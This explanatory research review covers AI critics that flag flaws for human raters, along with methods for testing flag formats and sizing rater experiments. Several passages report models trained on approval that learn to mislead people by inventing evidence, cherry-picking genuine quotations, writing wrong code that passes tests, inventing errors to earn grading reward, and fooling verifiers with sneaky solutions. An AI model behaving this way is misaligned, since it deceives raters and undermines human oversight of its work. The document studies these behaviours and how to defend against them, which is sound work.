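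The training used stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, the reward came from a reward model trained either on general chatbot preferences or on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
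|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

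The models had invented evidence before training, but afterwards people found the inventions more convincing. The trained models also chose real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which misled even people who looked them up. The models' wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. People spent about as long on the trained models' output as before, so they were not trying less hard. A critic could likewise learn which checks raters tend to make and write false flags that pass those checks.

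In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but had no way to check whether it was correct.

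They repeated the training on the questions with the general-preferences reward, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the original result may also depend on the model. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models on the other two rewards. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

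Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding models for approval gives them an incentive to mislead, and two other results support this. Wen and colleagues found in a comparison that models rewarded for actually being correct became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic also learned to exploit its judge, even though the judge saw the whole problem and solution.

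The criticism makes the 2024 experiment weaker evidence about chatbots in general, but arguably more relevant to critics. A rater who can't check the reasons for a flag is much like a reward model that doesn't have access to the passage.

### Solutions trained to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. They first showed that rewarding only correct answers made a model's solutions accurate but hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the later solutions less accurately and more slowly than the early ones.

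The alternative method trains two models in rounds. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then learns two roles. Both are rewarded for convincing the verifier, the helpful role with correct solutions and the sneaky role with incorrect ones. Solutions from both roles are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, which makes the verifier harder to fool.

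Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the prover wrote before training, and the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution for readers might reduce this tax. A developer could split a critic in the same way, with one model finding the flaw and another writing the justification.

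The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge as training went on. This suggests that text that fools a small model tends to fool people too, but the human data come from a pilot study with design flaws.

One variant rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover eventually learned to do this with wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on those solutions generally delayed the collapse, and some larger verifiers eventually withstood the attack for as long as the researchers ran it.

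### Persuading people about conspiracy theories

Rewarding critics for being believed would do less harm if truth were naturally more persuasive than falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. An automatic fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

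In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not significant, and across several models, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), so a developer who rewarded chatbots for such ratings would have favoured the misleading one. But when the researchers combined all four experiments, the chatbots that argued against the theories got better ratings.

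Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When a chatbot later disclosed and corrected its false claims, misled participants' belief fell below where it had started. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

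But even under that instruction, the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about five points. A chatbot can mislead people by selecting true facts, and the same is probably true when people judge flaws, because a critic can use genuine quotations to support a claim that a flaw exists when it doesn't.

The finding that true and false arguments were equally persuasive applies less well to flags. Participants could hardly check a dozen claims during a conversation, but a rater has the work at hand and may be able to run it. The chatbots could also adapt to each reply, while a flag is usually one short text. The experiments are therefore most relevant to flags that a rater cannot check, such as a claim about an unfamiliar software library.

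### Rewards that depend on truth

A developer can score flags by comparing them with flaws whose locations are known, such as the bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT. The developer has to score the reported flaw as well as the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' grades. They noticed that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and inventing the errors. So they used experts' assessments to train a second model to judge whether the reported errors existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the first model's reward by the second model's score.

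The critiques' average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. However, the second model also supplied these quality scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that model. Planted flaws also leave a critic's other flags unlabeled, as with CriticGPT.

Another remedy is to reward critics only for support that passes a check. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic proposes an error in a text and an external validator checks whether the error is real. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, the model that wrote the texts did not become meaningfully more factually accurate. The model also improved little against a critic that had stopped learning, because it evaded the critic's fixed habits and wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect.

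A reward for flaws that a check confirms is only as reliable as the check. If the critic wrote the test, for example, someone still has to determine whether the test expects the right result, which is known as the oracle problem. The reward also gives the critic no reason to mention flaws that no check can show.

The developer can also penalise accepted false flags. If each one subtracts a point instead of adding one, the reward per flag in the 100-flag example becomes 0.26 for bare flags, 0.27 for prose and 0.50 for runnable tests. Tests earn the most, and prose loses nearly all its advantage over bare flags. Kenton and colleagues similarly rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same kind of model learned to classify solutions reasonably well by itself. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to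 change.

Penalties require labels, but perhaps not for every flag. Suppose the developer knows which flags are false on 10% of the training items, and the critic can't tell which items these are. Elsewhere, every accepted flag earns a point. If an accepted false flag on a labelled item costs K points, a false flag earns on average

F × (0.9 − 0.1 × K)

When K is above 9, this is negative, and making a false flag more believable lowers the critic's reward.

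Such a large penalty makes mistakes in the labels more harmful. In the study of Django patches, most of the reviews counted as false alarms had described real defects, and a critic that lost ten points for each would learn not to mention such defects. A critic can also become too cautious without a penalty. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewarded a critic according to the answers another model gave after reading its critiques, and the critic became too conservative, encouraging the other model to leave its answers unchanged. The paper addressed this by rewarding the critic first for telling right answers from wrong ones, and only later for helping to improve them as well.

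## How can a team test which format suits its raters?

A team can show different raters the same flags in different formats, using work whose flaws it already knows. Published results are a poor substitute because the team's own raters and critic may behave differently from those studied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that many experiments use lay people or crowd workers and some use unrealistic AI systems.

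### Flags with known answers

The best material is probably the team's own past work, such as programs whose bugs were found later or reports it had to correct. Public datasets can supply what is missing. For example, the programming part of FindTheFlaws has 1,266 usable arguments about whether a program is correct, with experts' annotations.

The critic the team plans to use then reviews all this work, and experts sort its flags into serious flaws, nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. More than one expert should judge each flag, because Recchia and colleagues found that a single clinician identified the annotated error in only 34% of the flawed solutions in the medical part of FindTheFlaws. Flags on which the experts disagree shouldn't count towards H or F, the acceptance rates for true and false flags.

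The critic writes four versions of every remaining flag:

- The bare claim.
- The claim with an argument in prose.
- The claim with a quotation or a pointer to the faulty step.
- The claim with a test or a counterexample.

The claim itself stays word for word the same, so that only the justification varies.

The false flags need all four versions too. If only the true flags had tests, raters could score perfectly by accepting every flag that came with one. A test for a false claim, such as that `n_lists` crashes when n is 0, may pass or may fail for an irrelevant reason, and the team should keep such tests as they are. In everyday use, discarding flags whose tests pass makes sense, but it changes which flags raters see, so the team should measure its effect separately.

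Some true flags, such as a complaint about needless complexity, can't be backed by a test. The team should compare formats using only flags that can be presented in every format, and count the flags it leaves out. If tests turn out best but suit only a third of the critic's flags, the team still has to choose a format for the rest.

### Why each rater sees only one format

The test has five groups of raters, one for each format and one that judges the same work unaided. The unaided group has no flags to accept, so it has no H or F, but comparing its final ratings with the other groups' shows whether the critic helps at all and whether raters rely on it too much.

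The team should randomly assign each rater to one format and show them every flag in that format. Mixing formats and comparing each rater with themselves would be cheaper, but the formats would probably affect one another. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false news headlines. When half of the false headlines had a warning, people rated the headlines without one as more accurate than a control group did. Some apparently took the missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story. Similarly, a bare flag may look suspicious among flags that come with tests, although it would look normal among other bare flags.

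Habits can also carry over from one format to the next. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin images, reports that earlier images and feedback have persistent effects on later decisions. A rater who has just run ten tests may keep running code when the next flag comes with only prose.

Raters who sit together may talk about the flags, which spreads habits between groups. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, describe the same problem with students who pass on a new teaching method to the control group. Their remedy is to randomly assign whole classes instead of individual students. A company could assign whole teams in the same way, although it would need more raters.

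### What to record

- **H and F**, from a question about whether each flag is correct.
- **The nitpick rate**, meaning the share of nitpicks that raters treat as serious. This needs a second question about whether the flag should change the rating of the work.
- **Time** per flag and per piece of work.
- **Use of the evidence**: whether the rater opened the source or ran the test, and what else they ran.
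- **The final rating** of the work, which the team compares with the rating it deserves.

Unless a team records how raters use the evidence, it can't tell whether the evidence failed to help or raters ignored it. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that few people used a computer aid when it was optional. The record should include the commands raters ran, because a rater can run a command that doesn't test the flag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects because they ran generic checks that could not reveal those defects.

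### How many raters the test needs

The number of judgements depends mainly on the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For two formats with false-flag acceptance rates F₁ and F₂, each group then needs

7.85 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₁ − F₂)²

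judgements of false flags. For 40% and 60% this is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. For 40% and 50% it is about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

This assumes that all the judgements are independent, but some raters are more credulous than others, so 20 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 20 people. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the result by

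1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of false flags that each rater judges and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same rater. With 20 flags each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95.

| Difference to detect | Judgements if independent | Judgements after correction | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% vs 60% | 95 | about 185 | 10 |
| 40% vs 50% | 385 | about 750 | 38 |

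The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, so by this standard it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

Giving each rater more flags reduces the number of raters needed, but only up to a point. With 40 false flags each, a group still needs 29 raters to detect the smaller difference, and no number of flags would bring that below 20. A small team may do better to test fewer formats. With about 20 raters, it could detect a 20-point difference between two formats, but it would have little hope of ranking four.

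The correlation of 0.05 is also a guess. At 0.2, the smaller difference would require 93 raters per group instead of 38. A pilot gives a better estimate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to data from a 57-person pilot, used the model to simulate larger experiments, and chose a sample of 300 participants. Estimates from small pilots are uncertain, so Rutterford and colleagues suggest considering a cautious value or revising the sample size partway through the study.

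Some further allowances are easy to forget:

- Comparing three formats with bare flags gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result. Correcting for this takes about a third more judgements.
- Some raters will drop out or fail basic checks. The researchers behind *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) recruited 551 people to end up with 85 usable ones in each of four groups. They excluded more people from the group without AI support than from the others, which can make groups differ even if the original assignment was random.
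- If every rater sees the same 20 false flags, the result may depend on those particular flags. Palod and colleagues gave everyone four problems in common and drew the other four at random, which is a reasonable compromise.

### Choosing a format by cost

H and F don't settle the choice until the team decides how bad each error is. Let M be the cost of missing a flaw and W the cost of wrongly condemning a piece of work. The best format is the one with the lowest value of

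M × missed flaws + W × works wrongly condemned

In the 100-flag example, suppose each flag concerns a different piece of work, every true flag is serious, and raters condemn the work whenever they accept the flag. Raters with bare flags miss 18 flaws and wrongly condemn 16 works. With prose they miss 9 and wrongly condemn 24, and with runnable tests they miss 6 and wrongly condemn 4. The table weights misses against wrongful condemnations at two ratios and gives the total for each format, along with the totals for accepting or rejecting every flag unread.

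| | M = 1, W = 2 | M = 3, W = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 50 | 86 |
| With prose | 57 | 75 |
| With a runnable test | 14 | 26 |
| Accept every flag | 80 | 80 |
| Reject every flag | 60 | 180 |

Tests are best in both columns. For flags that can't have a test, the choice between bare flags and prose depends on how bad a missed flaw (M) is compared with a wrong condemnation (W). Bare flags are better when a wrong condemnation is twice as bad as a missed flaw, and prose is better when a missed flaw is one and a half times as bad as a wrong condemnation. The two formats are equally good when M is about 0.9 times W.

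When one error is much worse than the other, human judgement may add nothing. If a missed flaw counts three times as much as a wrong condemnation, accepting every flag gives a total weighted error of 40 (with W = 1), compared with 51 for raters given prose. The team should therefore include the two policies that involve no reading in the comparison, as well as the unaided group.

If one unit of cost is ten minutes of work, then in the right-hand column tests save about five minutes per flag compared with prose. A test that takes longer than that to set up and run would not be worth using.

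Nitpicks can reverse the choice between bare flags and prose. Suppose that 30 of the 60 true flags are nitpicks and that raters condemn the work whenever they accept one. With M = 3 and W = 2, the total loss is 101 for bare flags and 112.5 for prose, so prose is no longer better. Rejecting every flag gives a loss of 90, and only tests do better, at 71. A team whose critic raises many nitpicks may gain more from teaching raters to ignore them than from changing the format.

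Real work often attracts several flags, so in the actual experiment the team should count errors in the final ratings instead of assuming that each accepted flag condemns one work. It should also fix M and W beforehand, tell the raters what they are, and use the same ratio in any bonus. If raters have to guess which error is worse, their guesses will differ, and the results will mix those guesses with the effect of the format. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten had told participants enough for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision.

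### What spoils the test

If raters can see a planted flaw at a glance, they will accept a true flag about it in any format, and H will be near 100% in every group. Invented false flags can be just as easy to reject, so the flags should come from a real critic. If raters in the unaided group find almost every flaw, the work is too easy.

**Unrealistic rates of false flags.** If 10% of a critic's flags are false, a rater has to read 200 flags to see 20 false ones. Raising the share to half would reduce the reading, but it could also change the raters' judgments, because people judge differently when targets are more common. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people search images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people mainly become less willing to report one, and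 so miss more of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when only one image in ten showed one. Taking a majority vote of seven students did not help.

This affects specialists too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment that slipped known cases into the normal work of a radiology practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was common. So a test with too many false flags will probably make raters look more vigilant than they are. It may also make the formats with evidence look better than they are, because raters who rarely meet a false flag have less reason to keep checking the evidence.

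Feedback after each flag teaches raters the answers to similar flags and how often the critic errs. Epping and colleagues showed that people learn such rates from feedback. On their medical image labeling platform, 20% of the cells in the real work were always cancerous. People missed fewer of these when the practice items with feedback were half cancerous rather than 20%. A team can give all raters the same few worked examples at the start, with a realistic share of mistaken flags, and withhold further feedback until the end. But if raters normally get feedback, a test without it would be unrealistic.

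Jain and colleagues found that quotations stopped helping once raters became more skilled. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last waves, so comparing a new format with an earlier unaided group would have made the format look better than it was. All the groups should work in the same period, with experienced raters spread evenly among them. The team can then compare early and late judgements within each group to see whether a format's advantage is fading.

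### When to repeat it

The results apply to one critic, one kind of work and one set of raters at a certain level of skill. A new critic is the clearest reason to repeat the test, because its false flags may be fewer but more persuasive. The same is true if the developer has trained the critic on raters' verdicts, since it may have learned what raters find convincing. A team should also repeat the test when it hires many new raters, moves to unfamiliar work, or finds that its raters have become much faster.

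If only the share of false flags changes, the team can first redo the calculation that weighs missed flaws against wrong condemnations, which takes minutes. For example, if only 20 of 100 flags are true and H and F stay the same, prose is better than bare flags only if a missed flaw is more than about five times as bad as a wrong condemnation. But H and F may change too, for the same reasons that unrealistic rates are a problem.

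Between full tests, a team can slip a few flags with known answers into ordinary work, with the raters' general consent, and correct any ratings that these flags affect. About a hundred judgements of false flags, spread over many raters, would be enough to estimate F to within roughly ten percentage points. The number in any week should be small, because adding many can change the behaviour that the team wants to measure. In the radiology experiment, the added cases raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding many more fake targets to a simulated screening task made people find more of the real ones but almost tripled false alarms.
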